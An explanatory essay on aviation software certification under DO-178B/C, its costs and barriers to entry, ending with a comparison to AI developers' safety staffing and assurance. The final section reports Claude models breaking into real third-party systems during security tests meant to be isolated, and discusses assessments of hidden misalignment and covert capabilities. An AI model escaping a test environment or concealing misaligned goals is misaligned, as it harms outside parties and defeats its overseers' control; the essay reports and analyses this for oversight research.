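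Under the U.S. Code's section on type certificates, the FAA approves a design when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the regulations. The applicant has to show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then needs a production certificate to build copies, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues when it finds that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. Certain new aircraft could once get an airworthiness certificate without meeting the requirements for a type certificate, but the FAA closed that route in 2006.

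Applicants can use DO-178C to show that their software meets the regulations. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". The circular is not mandatory, but an applicant who chooses to use it must follow it in all applicable respects.

An applicant who wants to use a method other than DO-178B can follow another FAA circular, *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011). The applicant describes the purpose of each objective it wants to replace, then argues from industry practice, research or other evidence that its method gives the same assurance. It should get the FAA's agreement before starting work, since a late proposal may delay the project. In Europe, EASA likewise requires an equivalent level of software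 safety and approves alternatives one product at a time.

This argument is hard to win, because the applicant has to match a standard whose own effect nobody has measured. Kesseler (2004) points out in *Integrating air transport elicits the need to harmonise software certification* that DO-178B's 66 requirements rest on engineers' consensus. A firm that follows DO-178C doesn't have to make the argument.

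Some projects negotiate exceptions. EGNOS, a European satellite navigation service, planned to meet only 40 of the 66 requirements in full and another four in part, because aviation made up too small a share of the service's use to justify the cost of some requirements. But the project had to defend each departure to the certifying authority, which took time and money.

Aircraft makers pass the requirement down to their suppliers. Boeing's *Software Quality Requirements for Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2005), a standard contract clause, requires the seller to run a software quality system that follows DO-178B and Boeing's own software standard. Boeing approves the seller's quality plan and may inspect its premises. United Technologies' *Aerospace Supplier Quality Requirements* (2013) covers suppliers to the equipment maker Collins Aerospace and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, along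 with their subcontractors. It makes DO-178 the "preferred approach" for airborne software and requires suppliers to get their plans approved before development starts. A supplier may propose another process but must persuade both its customer and the regulator.

### The 787's brakes

Boeing, for example, bought the 787's brake control system from a unit of General Electric, which subcontracted it to Hydro-Aire, part of the engineering company Crane. The software was Level A, according to Triakis (2008), whose simulation tool ran it for coverage testing.

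In July 2008, the head of Boeing's 787 programme said the brake software was the latest problem threatening the first flight. "It's not that the brakes don't work, it's the traceability of the software," he said, as Reuters reported. Crane, the supplier, had to rewrite parts of the software so that it could verify them for certification. Airlines had by then ordered 896 of the aircraft, worth nearly $150 billion at list prices. Parts shortages and unfinished work by other suppliers had already caused much longer delays.

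NLR's project shows that a firm that postpones the certification evidence must still produce it later. The customer wanted working software quickly so that it could develop the displays in parallel. The team skipped the formal reviews, delivered four early versions and incorporated about 150 changes to the system requirements. The early versions were useful, but all the formal verification and MC/DC testing remained. Kesseler and van de Sluis expected costly rework and couldn't tell how much of the time saved they would lose during certification.

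### Why firms can bear the cost

Kesseler and van de Sluis write that DO-178B provides a worldwide "level playing field" for competing firms. Suppose certification adds $1 million to the cost of each aircraft. If only one of two rival manufacturers had to pay it, that firm would either accept a lower profit or risk losing orders. When both must pay, neither can undercut the other by skipping the work, and both can charge more.

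Certification costs affect aircraft prices slowly. A manufacturer has already spent the money by the time it sells the first aircraft, and it can't recover it by charging more than airlines will pay. But firms won't start new programmes unless they expect prices to cover the cost, so over time prices have to include it.

A long production run makes the cost per aircraft small. No public accounts seem to show how much of an airliner programme's cost goes to certified software, but the 787's order book allows a rough estimate of the software's cost as a share of sales. The table uses the earlier assumption that Level A adds $20 million to the cost of a system like Harpia's. The 787's average list price was about $167 million.

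| Systems like Harpia's on each aircraft | Added cost for the programme | Added cost per aircraft, 896 sold | Share of list price, 896 sold | Share of list price, 100 sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $22,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | $200 million | $223,000 | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| 50 | $1 billion | $1.1 million | 0.7% | 6% |

Including the work that firms would do anyway, the certified software would cost about twice as much, or roughly 0.3–1.4% of sales for 10 to 50 systems. Airlines usually pay well below list price, so the real shares are higher. But 50 systems is probably too many, since much of an airliner's software is less critical than Harpia's. For a successful airliner, compliance probably adds around 1% of the price or less, which few airlines would notice. A manufacturer that sells only 100 aircraft has a much harder time recovering the cost.

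Firms can also spread the cost over several programmes. Kesseler describes vendors that sell an operating system kernel with all the evidence needed to certify it, so the buyer has to certify only its own application.

The burden can be much heavier for a supplier than for the manufacturer of the whole aircraft. Crane told investors that it spent about 27% of its 2008 aerospace sales on engineering, mainly because of the 787 and the A400M military transport. Crane's *Form 10-K* filings for 2008 and 2009 report research and development spending for the whole company, most of it in aerospace and electronics.

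| Year | Research and development | Received from customers for such work |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $69.7 million | $8.8 million |
| 2007 | $106.8 million | $8.4 million |
| 2008 | $153.4 million | $15.5 million |
| 2009 | $98.7 million | $8.1 million |

Over the four years, customers' payments for development came to less than a tenth of what Crane spent. Crane had to recover the rest through later sales of equipment and parts. These figures cover all development, including an unknown amount for certification.

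FlightGlobal reported that when Boeing revised the aircraft's requirements, Crane said it did not have to do the extra brake development without customer funding and began talks with General Electric's aviation unit about who would pay. The Polish aviation magazine Altair later reported that Crane expected $18.9 million for the modifications. A supplier may have to carry the cost of the original evidence for years, but it has a better claim to immediate payment when the customer changes the requirements.

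### One body of evidence for several markets

An aircraft maker needs approval in every country where an airline wants to register its aircraft. According to Kesseler, over about ten years Airbus obtained 13 type certificates from the European authorities, 13 from the FAA and 130 from other countries. Boeing obtained 200 in addition to its original FAA certificates. If each country had required its own kind of software evidence, developers would have repeated much of their work many times.

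A shared standard avoids most of this repetition. The FAA and EASA treat DO-178C and its European counterpart, ED-12C, as equivalent, and they wrote their 2017 guidance to match as closely as practicable. Aviation Today (2017) reported that EASA said this would allow more "mutual recognition of each other's activities" in software certification.

Authorities recognize each other's approvals most fully for individual pieces of equipment. A manufacturer can get a radio or a flight computer approved against a minimum performance standard before an aircraft is chosen for it. Since 2016, European and American manufacturers have been able to sell such equipment in each other's markets without a second approval. The FAA describes similar arrangements with Canada and Brazil. Under EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures*, an agreement with the FAA, "acceptance" means that the second authority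 relies on the first one's approval and issues none of its own. The second authority checks a sample of these approvals each year.

However, an equipment approval doesn't permit installation in an aircraft, and the second authority may still examine a new aircraft design. In 2004, Kesseler thought the United States and Europe had "a long way to go" before they fully recognised each other's certificates. Aviation Today (2017) reported that the 2017 revision of their agreement allowed more approvals without a second technical review, but only in certain cases.

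Recognition also makes alternatives to DO-178C less attractive, because other authorities may reject an alternative the FAA has accepted, as the FAA itself warns. Suppose a new method would save a firm $3 million but cost $1 million to justify to each authority. A firm that sells only in the United States would gain $2 million. A firm that had to persuade four authorities would lose $1 million, so it would do better to follow the standard.

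### Why buyers ask for SIL certificates

Most industries that use IEC 61508 have no equivalent of the type certificate. A factory can usually buy a safety controller without a SIL certificate if its engineers are willing to assess the controller themselves. The pressure to certify comes mainly from buyers, plant operators, and insurers who want some assurance about the plants they cover.

Kesseler describes how an independent party can certify a commercial product to a given SIL if its maker followed a compliant development process. Buyers value certification because it spares each of them a full assessment. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 plants want the same controller, and assessing it from scratch would cost each of them $30,000, or $6 million in total. If the maker pays $500,000 for a certificate and each plant spends $5,000 checking that the controller suits its own use, the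 total is $1.5 million. The maker can recover the $500,000 by charging each plant $2,500 more, and each plant still saves $22,500.

A maker of industrial equipment can therefore treat certification as an ordinary investment. If few of its customers ask for a certificate, it can sell without one and lose only some orders, whereas a maker of flight controls would lose them all. There seem to be no public figures on how often buyers or insurers insist on certificates, so it is unclear how strong this pressure is.

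A SIL certificate also doesn't help a firm sell to aircraft makers. Kesseler notes that DO-178B didn't waive any of its requirements for products certified under other safety standards. A firm that wants to sell the same software in both markets may have to pay for two sets of evidence.

### Complaints to the FAA

Aviation firms complained about the cost, which led the FAA to set up the streamlining programme behind the 1999 survey. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that an RTCA task force had also concluded that the FAA's certification process was failing to keep up with the growth of aviation, and that this was raising manufacturers' costs. The programme was to find out whether the FAA could reduce the cost and time of certification without making aircraft less safe.

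At the first of two public workshops in 1998, participants raised more than 200 concerns, which the team condensed into 14 issues. Four of these were about DO-178B itself:

- It was unclear whether some of the required activities were effective.
- It was unclear whether the standard added anything to accepted industry practice.
- The standard did not deal adequately with the effect of software on the safety of the whole system.
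- It left too little room for innovation.

Most of the others were about the approval process. For example, FAA offices interpreted the same policy differently, and working with foreign authorities was difficult. A firm could therefore support the standard and still complain about what it cost to get approval.

The workshops were voluntary, so people with grievances were probably more likely to attend. Respondents to the later survey were less critical. About 70% were satisfied with the FAA's software approval process or neutral about it, and 30% were dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction was slightly more common among people who had completed at least six DO-178B certifications than among those who had completed one to five, so inexperience doesn't explain it. The team concluded that poor written guidance appeared to be causing major delays and unnecessary spending. Better guidance could reduce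 that part of the cost without removing any objectives.

### Paying for access and paying for safety

Firms may complain about the cost of certification and still pay it because they need certification to sell their product. Suppose a new flight computer would earn $100 million before compliance costs, and DO-178C compliance adds $20 million in costs but prevents $5 million of expected accident losses. The firm pays because it would earn $85 million with certification and nothing without it. It would pay even if the work prevented no losses. If regulators dropped the requirement, the firm would keep only the activities that were worth their cost.

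Near-universal compliance among avionics firms is therefore poor evidence that they think the standard is worth its cost. The 1999 survey provides better evidence. Without the requirement, most firms would have kept up their traceability work but cut back on MC/DC. Market access is thus the main explanation for much of the spending on MC/DC, while firms seem to have wanted most of the traceability for their own use.

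However, the aviation industry's own engineers helped write DO-178, and they kept MC/DC when they revised the standard in 2011. Some of them presumably thought it was worth having. But the committee worked by consensus, so opponents of MC/DC would have had to persuade its supporters, and everyone knew regulators had to accept the result. Firms may also have preferred a demanding standard they understood to a lighter one that left each FAA office to decide what was enough.

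## Who gains when certification is expensive

A firm that has already paid for certification may want it to stay expensive, because the expense could keep new competitors away. This argument often combines three claims: that certification deters entry, that established firms earn more as a result, and that those firms supported strict standards for that reason. Critics also accuse some AI firms of supporting strict standards for that reason. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a rule can keep newcomers out even if nobody designed it to, and a firm can profit from a rule it opposed.

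### How a costly rule can pay

The economist Stigler made the best-known version of the argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Firms prefer this to a cash subsidy because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. One example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

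The board could simply refuse a newcomer, whereas any firm that produces the evidence DO-178C calls for can seek approval. If the standard deters entry, it does so through cost. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, show how a large firm can profit from a rule that raises costs for itself and its small rivals. The rivals produce less, so the price rises. The large firm gains if the price at which it can sell its old output rises by more than its own average cost. In their model, this requires

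rivals' extra marginal cost ÷ large firm's extra average cost > 1 + *ε* ÷ ((1 − *σ*) × *ε*ₛ)

Here *ε* measures how strongly demand responds to price, *ε*ₛ measures how strongly the rivals' output responds, and *σ* is the large firm's market share. With *σ* = 0.5, *ε* = 1 and *ε*ₛ = 2, the right-hand side is 2, so the rule has to raise the rivals' costs by more than twice as much as the large firm's.

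Certification hardly affects marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, because a firm pays for most of the work once per design. In the invented example below, two firms make cockpit displays for $7,000 each and sell them for $10,000, and a new rule requires each firm to spend $6 million on certification.

| | Established firm | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Displays sold | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Profit before the rule | $30 million | $3 million |
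| Certification cost per display | $600 | $6,000 |
| Profit after the rule, at the same price and sales | $24 million | −$3 million |

The newcomer leaves the market, but the established firm is worse off than before. Even if it wins all of the newcomer's customers, it earns only $27 million. It gains from the rule only if losing a competitor lets it raise its price by more than about $273. At $10,500 a display, it would earn $32.5 million, assuming the higher price didn't reduce sales.

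Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can profit from a fixed cost that falls equally on everyone if the cost drives out a competitor, even when the firm is no larger than its rival. Suppose two identical firms would each earn $40 million before certification costs, while one firm alone would earn $100 million because it could charge more. If certification cost each firm $50 million, both would lose money by competing, but a firm left alone in the market would earn $50 million after paying for certification, $10 million more than it would have earned with a rival and no certification.

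| Certification cost | Does the rival enter? | Established firm's profit if it pays too | Its profit if its old approval still counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $40 million | $40 million |
| $20 million | Yes | $20 million | $40 million |
| $45 million | No | $55 million | $100 million |
| $70 million | No | $30 million | $100 million |

If the established firm has to pay too, it gains only when the cost is between $40 million and $60 million. Below that range the rival still enters, and above it the firm pays more than it gains from keeping the rival out. The upper limit doesn't apply to a firm whose old approval still counts, so that firm has the most to gain from an expensive rule.

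### Experience and old approvals

The 1999 survey of avionics engineers found some evidence that companies with many approvals have an advantage. Their respondents attributed less cost to quality assurance than respondents from companies with few approvals, and the correlation was statistically significant. Hayhurst and colleagues suggest that the busier companies spread the same staff and infrastructure over several projects. The reported cost of independence also fell as experience with DO-178B increased.

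This advantage is probably modest. Of all respondents, 58% called the cost of quality assurance small or negligible, so there wasn't much to save. The survey report mentions no similar pattern for MC/DC or traceability, which more respondents found expensive. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that handles quality assurance cheaply may win more work. And a newcomer can acquire some of the missing experience by hiring engineers who have it.

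In Europe, EASA's 2017 guidance gives established firms a more formal advantage. A firm that built its development processes around DO-178B may keep using them for new software, while a firm setting up new processes should follow DO-178C. Among other conditions, the established firm's processes must have no known deficiencies, and the firm must already have used them for a certified product at the same software level or higher. A firm that has only certified Level C software therefore can't use this route for Level A.

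The two versions of the standard are similar, so the firm probably saves mainly by not having to rewrite its plans, retrain its staff or qualify its tools under the new rules.

Reusing old software can save far more. If a firm installs approved software unmodified in another aircraft, EASA may accept the original approval as the basis for the new one, provided the software level is high enough and the firm has resolved any safety problems. A competitor starting from nothing would pay the whole added cost, about $20 million for a system like Harpia's under the earlier assumptions. The established firm's situation would then be close to the one shown in the last column of the table above.

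Neither provision shows that established firms wanted to exclude anyone. Making every firm redo its approved software would be expensive, and the changes might introduce new errors. A regulator concerned only with safety could reasonably have written the same rules.

Approved products can also earn money for decades. TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts, estimates in its fiscal 2024 annual report that 55% of its sales came from the aftermarket, where its gross margins have historically been higher than on sales to aircraft manufacturers. Once an aircraft design includes one of its parts, TransDigm expects to sell replacements for the 25 to 30 years that each aircraft flies. Certification probably protects some of this income, because a competitor needs approval for its own version of the part. But about 90% of TransDigm's sales come from proprietary products, which would be hard to copy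 anyway, and many of these products, such as seat belts and latches, contain no software.

### Certified and experimental instruments

Americans who build their own aircraft can fly them under an experimental certificate and fit instruments that the FAA has not approved. Some manufacturers sell nearly the same instrument to these builders and to owners of certified aircraft, so the price difference is a rough estimate of what certification costs the buyer.

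One such instrument is the Garmin G5, a small electronic display that replaces the mechanical dial showing whether the aircraft is level. AVweb's *Garmin Announces STC For Its Experimental G5 Flight Instrument* (2016) gives an expected price of $2,149 for the certified version. Trescott's *Low Cost, Garmin G5 Electronic Flight Instrument* gives a starting price of $1,199 for the experimental version. The certified price is 79% higher, but the magazine Kitplanes reports that it included an installation kit, a backup battery and the approval to install the instrument. Garmin's *Experimental Solutions Pricing Worksheet* later listed the kit and battery at $401 together. Adding them to the experimental price reduces the difference to 34%.

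Prices for the uAvionix AV-30, a similar display, are easier to compare because one dealer, Sarasota Avionics, advertised the certified and experimental versions at the same time in *uAvionix Father's Day Special 2025* (2025). The table also includes later G5 prices from two different dealers. The certified price is the lowest in eshop.aero's *G5 Electronic Flight Instrument for Certificated Aircraft*, and the experimental price is the list price in Roger Wilco Aviation Services' *G5 Electronic Flight Instrument for Experimental/LSA Aircraft*.

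The last product is Garmin's G3X Touch, a much larger display. Its certified price comes from AVweb's trade show report, *AEA*. Its experimental price is the sum of the prices for the display and a standard set of sensors, based on an older Garmin price sheet reproduced by Manuals.plus.

| Product | Certified | Experimental | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-30, same dealer, June 2025 | $2,299 | $1,849 | $450 (24%) |
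| G5, early prices, with kit and battery | $2,149 | $1,600 | $549 (34%) |
| G5, later prices, contents may differ | $2,825 | $1,850 | $975 (53%) |
| G3X Touch, 10-inch, contents may differ | $9,995 | $6,100 | $3,895 (64%) |

The gap is smallest where the products and dates match best, so a quarter to a third is probably a better estimate than a half or more. Certification may account for only part of it. Owners had to buy the certified G5 from a Garmin dealer and have the dealer install it, so the price may include a larger dealer margin. Garmin may also charge more because owners of certified aircraft have fewer alternatives. On the other hand, buyers paid more for a certified G5 that initially did less than the experimental one. It could not control an autopilot or show the glideslope, the descent path to the runway.

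A higher price doesn't necessarily mean a higher profit. Suppose certifying the G5 cost $3 million, an invented figure, and Garmin received the whole $549 price gap. It would gain about $2.5 million on 10,000 sales but lose about $1.9 million on 2,000. The price gap is evidence that buyers pay for certification, but we can't tell from it whether established firms benefit.

The order in which firms entered this market is more informative. Dynon, which made displays for home-built aircraft, had a version for certified aircraft before Garmin announced the certified G5. AVweb described Garmin's certified G3X Touch as a direct competitor to Dynon in a market that was already fairly competitive. Plane & Pilot's *Game-Changing Avionics From Garmin* credits the FAA with allowing products from the experimental market into older certified aircraft.

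Dynon, a newcomer, entered the certified market once the regulator made approval easier, and an established firm soon offered low-cost products of its own. This suggests that the earlier cost of approval had kept some competitors out. Easier approval was only part of the reason, because screens and sensors had become cheaper and Dynon already had a product and customers.

### SpaceJet and the electric aircraft makers

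The SpaceJet shows that certification can stop even a large and wealthy newcomer. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched the regional jet in 2008 and planned to deliver the first one in 2013. The aircraft first flew in 2015, but in 2017 Mitsubishi announced a further delay of two years, partly because it had to rearrange the avionics and wiring to meet certification requirements. It froze most of the work in 2020 and cancelled the programme in February 2023, after spending a reported 1 trillion yen, or about $7.5 billion.

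Mitsubishi admitted that it had not understood how complex certifying an airliner would be. It had built aircraft parts for Boeing for decades, so its problem was inexperience in certifying a complete modern airliner, not a lack of money or engineers. It hired foreign specialists too late to keep the program on schedule.

The programme had other problems. Many American airlines' contracts with their pilots limit the size of aircraft that regional partners can fly, and the main version was too heavy. Mitsubishi had expected the airlines to negotiate looser limits, but they didn't. The pandemic then cut demand for new aircraft. A certified SpaceJet might still have sold badly. The share of the $7.5 billion that went on certification is unknown.

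The cancellation helped Embraer of Brazil, an established manufacturer, by removing a potential new competitor. With Bombardier's regional jet out of production, Embraer was the only company still making new jets of the size those pilot contracts favour. Embraer's gain doesn't show that it had asked for strict certification, and it had to certify its own aircraft too.

Makers of electric air taxis face a similar test. Joby Aviation, a Californian company, spent $1.9 billion on research and development from 2021 to 2025, according to figures compiled by edgar.tools. Annual spending rose from $198 million to $581 million. These totals cover designing and testing a new kind of aircraft as well as certification, which Joby doesn't report separately.

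Time may be a bigger obstacle for such a company than the cost of preparing the evidence. Joby Aviation reported record progress on the fourth stage of type certification in *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2026). By November 2026, however, Joby and its rival Archer had both moved their first passenger operations to 2027, according to Ryan's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026).

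Joby lost $929.8 million in 2025. Santa Cruz Works' *Joby's Q4 2025* attributes the loss to certification, preparations for manufacturing and running a passenger business that Joby had bought. If certification is delayed, an established manufacturer can pay its engineers from sales of older aircraft, but a newcomer has to keep raising money from investors.

Joby Aviation (2026) reported almost $2.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March, enough for about four years of research and development at the 2025 rate if it spent money on nothing else. Two German companies developing electric aircraft, Lilium and Volocopter, filed for insolvency in late 2024 before regulators had approved their aircraft. Certification was only one of the reasons they ran short of money, because unproven technology and uncertain demand also made investors cautious.

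Certification raises the amount of money a newcomer needs, but it hasn't stopped investors from putting billions into new aircraft makers. It probably deters more small firms from ever starting, and those firms leave no accounts to study. If Joby succeeds, it will become an established firm, with approved designs and experienced staff that later competitors lack.

### What established firms asked for

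Established firms in the small-aircraft industry supported making certification cheaper, which suggests they did not want it to stay expensive. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, whose members include Cirrus, Piper, Garmin and Cessna's parent company, Textron, campaigned for simpler rules. Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act in 2013, and the FAA's rewrite of Part 23, its design rules for small aircraft, took effect in 2017. The new version replaced many detailed requirements with general safety goals, which manufacturers can meet by following industry standards that the FAA accepts. Supporters hoped the changes would double safety and halve costs.

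Piston aircraft deliveries rose from roughly 1,000 in 2016 to nearly 1,800 in 2024, by the association's count. The rewrite probably explains little of this increase, because many of those aircraft were pre-2017 designs, such as the Cessna 172 and the Cirrus SR22.

In 2025 the FAA went further with a rule called MOSAIC, which allows larger and faster aircraft, with up to four seats, into the light-sport category. Aircraft in this category need no type certificate; the manufacturer instead declares that they meet industry standards. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents amateur builders and private pilots, was one of the rule's strongest supporters. Its support is weak evidence of what established manufacturers wanted. The provisions for new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they have brought in new competitors.

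The manufacturers' support for the Part 23 rewrite is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears. A company selling new small aircraft competes with used aircraft, whose makers paid for certification long ago, and with kits for home builders, which need no type certificate. Strict rules raise the company's costs but hardly affect these rivals, so the condition in Salop and Scheffman's model isn't met, and a purely selfish manufacturer would ask for cheaper certification. Airliner manufacturers have less reason to, because they compete with used airliners but not with uncertified aircraft.

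The complaints that led to the 1999 survey are more relevant, because they concerned DO-178B itself and came from an industry in which direct competitors had to meet the same standard. But a firm can want both a cheaper approval process and a high barrier for newcomers. Making FAA offices more consistent, for example, would save established firms money without removing any of the standard's objectives, though it might help newcomers even more, since they know less about what each office expects.

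Economists have noticed the same difficulty in other industries. According to a 2021 retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why regulation begins, because industries often oppose new rules. Another ProMarket article says Stigler "overclaims" in describing regulation as something industry generally acquires for itself. Stigler accepted that some regulation burdens the industry, but treated it as the exception. He also noted that politics can favour small firms. Under US oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

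The evidence that certification deters some newcomers is fairly good, though the size of the effect is unknown. Some established firms have probably benefited, as Embraer did, but no public accounts show whether they gained more than they paid for their own certification. The accusation that established firms shaped the standards to hurt competitors has the least support. Their engineers helped write DO-178C, which gave them an opportunity to do so, but no public record seems to show a firm defending an objective for that reason.

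## Safety spending at frontier AI developers compared with verification budgets

No frontier AI developer seems to publish its total safety spending. The public evidence is mainly outside counts of staff, the accounts of one company preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI's 2023 promise about computing power.

### Staff, money and computing power

Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees worked on safety full-time, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

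The figure of 373 omits people who work on safety only part of the time, and according to the summary, the count has no clear definition of safety work. The total is also uncertain because OpenAI and Anthropic report their staff numbers only sporadically, according to the research group Epoch AI. Publications are an even weaker measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the companies' papers and blog posts by title, but titles don't show how many people worked on the research or how much it cost.

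Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion for the first half of the year, so operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Compute (computing power) and infrastructure made up 53% of that. The article gives no separate figure for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz thought the company was downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company courting investors has a reason to do that, so Anthropic could be spending more on safety than the filing's tone suggests.

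OpenAI came closest to stating what share of its computing power goes to safety. In July 2023 it promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. Fortune (2025) recounts that one of them, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic and criticised OpenAI for focusing on "shiny products". Fortune had reported in 2024, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI never delivered the promised share. Even if it had, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be a small part of what the company uses now.

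### Why shares of total spending mislead

An avionics firm's verification budget pays for evidence about one product. An AI developer's safety spending can include research that may only help with later models, pre-release tests, filters that block misuse, and moderation of what users post. Safety spending usually excludes ordinary quality testing, such as checking whether a model writes working code, although an avionics firm would count such testing as verification.

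Computing power distorts the comparison even more. Suppose Anthropic had 100 full-time safety staff who each cost $1 million a year, both invented figures. Their pay for six months would be $50 million, or 0.3% of the company's operating costs (0.6% excluding compute and infrastructure). If those staff also used 5% of the compute budget, that would add $447 million, about nine times their pay. An outsider who doesn't know how much computing power goes to safety could therefore be off by a factor of several when estimating total safety spending.

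### Assurance labour and development labour

Leaving out compute allows a fairer comparison:

ratio = labour spent on assurance ÷ labour spent on development

If verification takes a share *v* of the labour on certified software and development takes the rest, the ratio of verification to development labour is *v* ÷ (1 − *v*). Brat's unsourced figures of 40–75% for avionics give ratios of 0.67 to 3.

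The number of safety staff at the four AI developers comes from Olson's count, but many of the other employees don't do development work. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier, so the share among existing staff is probably below 30%. Other employees work in finance, law or recruitment. The table starts from 11,000 employees, and all its assumptions are guesses.

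| Assumptions | Assurance staff | Development staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of employees are in sales; half the safety staff do long-term research and count on neither side | 187 | 7,327 | 0.03 |
| 30% are in sales; all the safety staff count as assurance | 373 | 7,327 | 0.05 |
| Half of all employees are technical | 373 | 5,127 | 0.07 |
| Half are technical; the true number of safety staff is three times Olson's | 1,119 | 4,381 | 0.26 |
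| The same, and developers spend a fifth of their time on ordinary testing | 1,995 | 3,505 | 0.57 |

If half of all employees at frontier AI companies have technical jobs, there is one safety specialist for about every 14 developers. If verification takes half the effort on Level A avionics software, the equivalent ratio is one verifier for each developer.

That overstates the difference, because the avionics figure includes ordinary testing and the AI figure doesn't. The last row corrects for this and comes close to the bottom of the avionics range, but it depends on two generous guesses. Safety specialists alone are easier to compare with the added cost of compliance, which earlier estimates put at 25–150% of what a firm would have spent anyway, or a ratio of 0.25 to 1.5. Olson's count gives a ratio of 0.05 to 0.07, less than a third of the low end of that range. AI developers therefore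 probably put much less labour into assurance than makers of Level A software do, unless people Olson didn't count do a lot of safety work.

Software also does some of the safety work, and a ratio based on staff numbers includes almost none of it. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then automatically scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute each, a person would have needed 153,000 hours to review those, more than half the hours that Harpia's entire project took.

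Automation also reduces the human labour in development. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a critic's list, one item of which is the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. As that share grows, headcounts will become a worse measure of both sides of the ratio.

### Why DO-178C's methods don't carry over

An AI developer that hired as many verifiers as an avionics firm couldn't give them the same work. Verification under DO-178C compares code with written requirements. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, numbers that a training program adjusts until the network does well on examples. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such functions as inferred from data rather than "hard-coded from requirements".

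Full MC/DC does not show that a neural network is safe. A simple network repeats one small calculation many times. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it isn't. The code for this contains one decision with one condition, so two tests achieve full MC/DC whether the weights make the network safe or dangerous.

Traceability fails too, because nobody can link most individual weights to a requirement. Dead code analysis can't help either, since a model may use every weight and still behave in ways nobody asked for.

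A developer can write some requirements for the whole model, such as refusing to help anyone make a nerve agent, and test the model against them. But a general-purpose model has to handle almost anything a user types, so the developer can't write a requirement for every case the way a flight control team tries to.

### Aviation's standard for machine learning

The aviation industry reached much the same view of its own standards. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that develop many aerospace standards, set up a joint committee on AI. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which the committee published in 2021, reviews why existing standards can't be relied on for AI. Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the two bodies concluded the industry would have to develop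 new means of compliance.

The committee's answer is a standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In an August presentation, SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE listed the document in 2025 as a draft due by 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the committee has finished it, and there are no public figures on what compliance would cost.

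The standard will probably be of limited use to frontier AI developers. The committee's earlier list of terms, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), concentrates on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example. In a typical case, a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the developer can specify which runways, distances and weather the network must handle, collect images that cover them, and measure how often it is wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model can't specify its range of uses in this way, and often there is no single right answer to compare with the model's.

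### What METR found in Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a certification file is its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August. In the section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, the argument is a series of judgements about likelihood. Anthropic considers it "unlikely", for example, that its models have strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they have a severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all their behaviour. An auditor can check whether a firm has tests for every high-level requirement, but has to form an opinion on whether "very unlikely" is right. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

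In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

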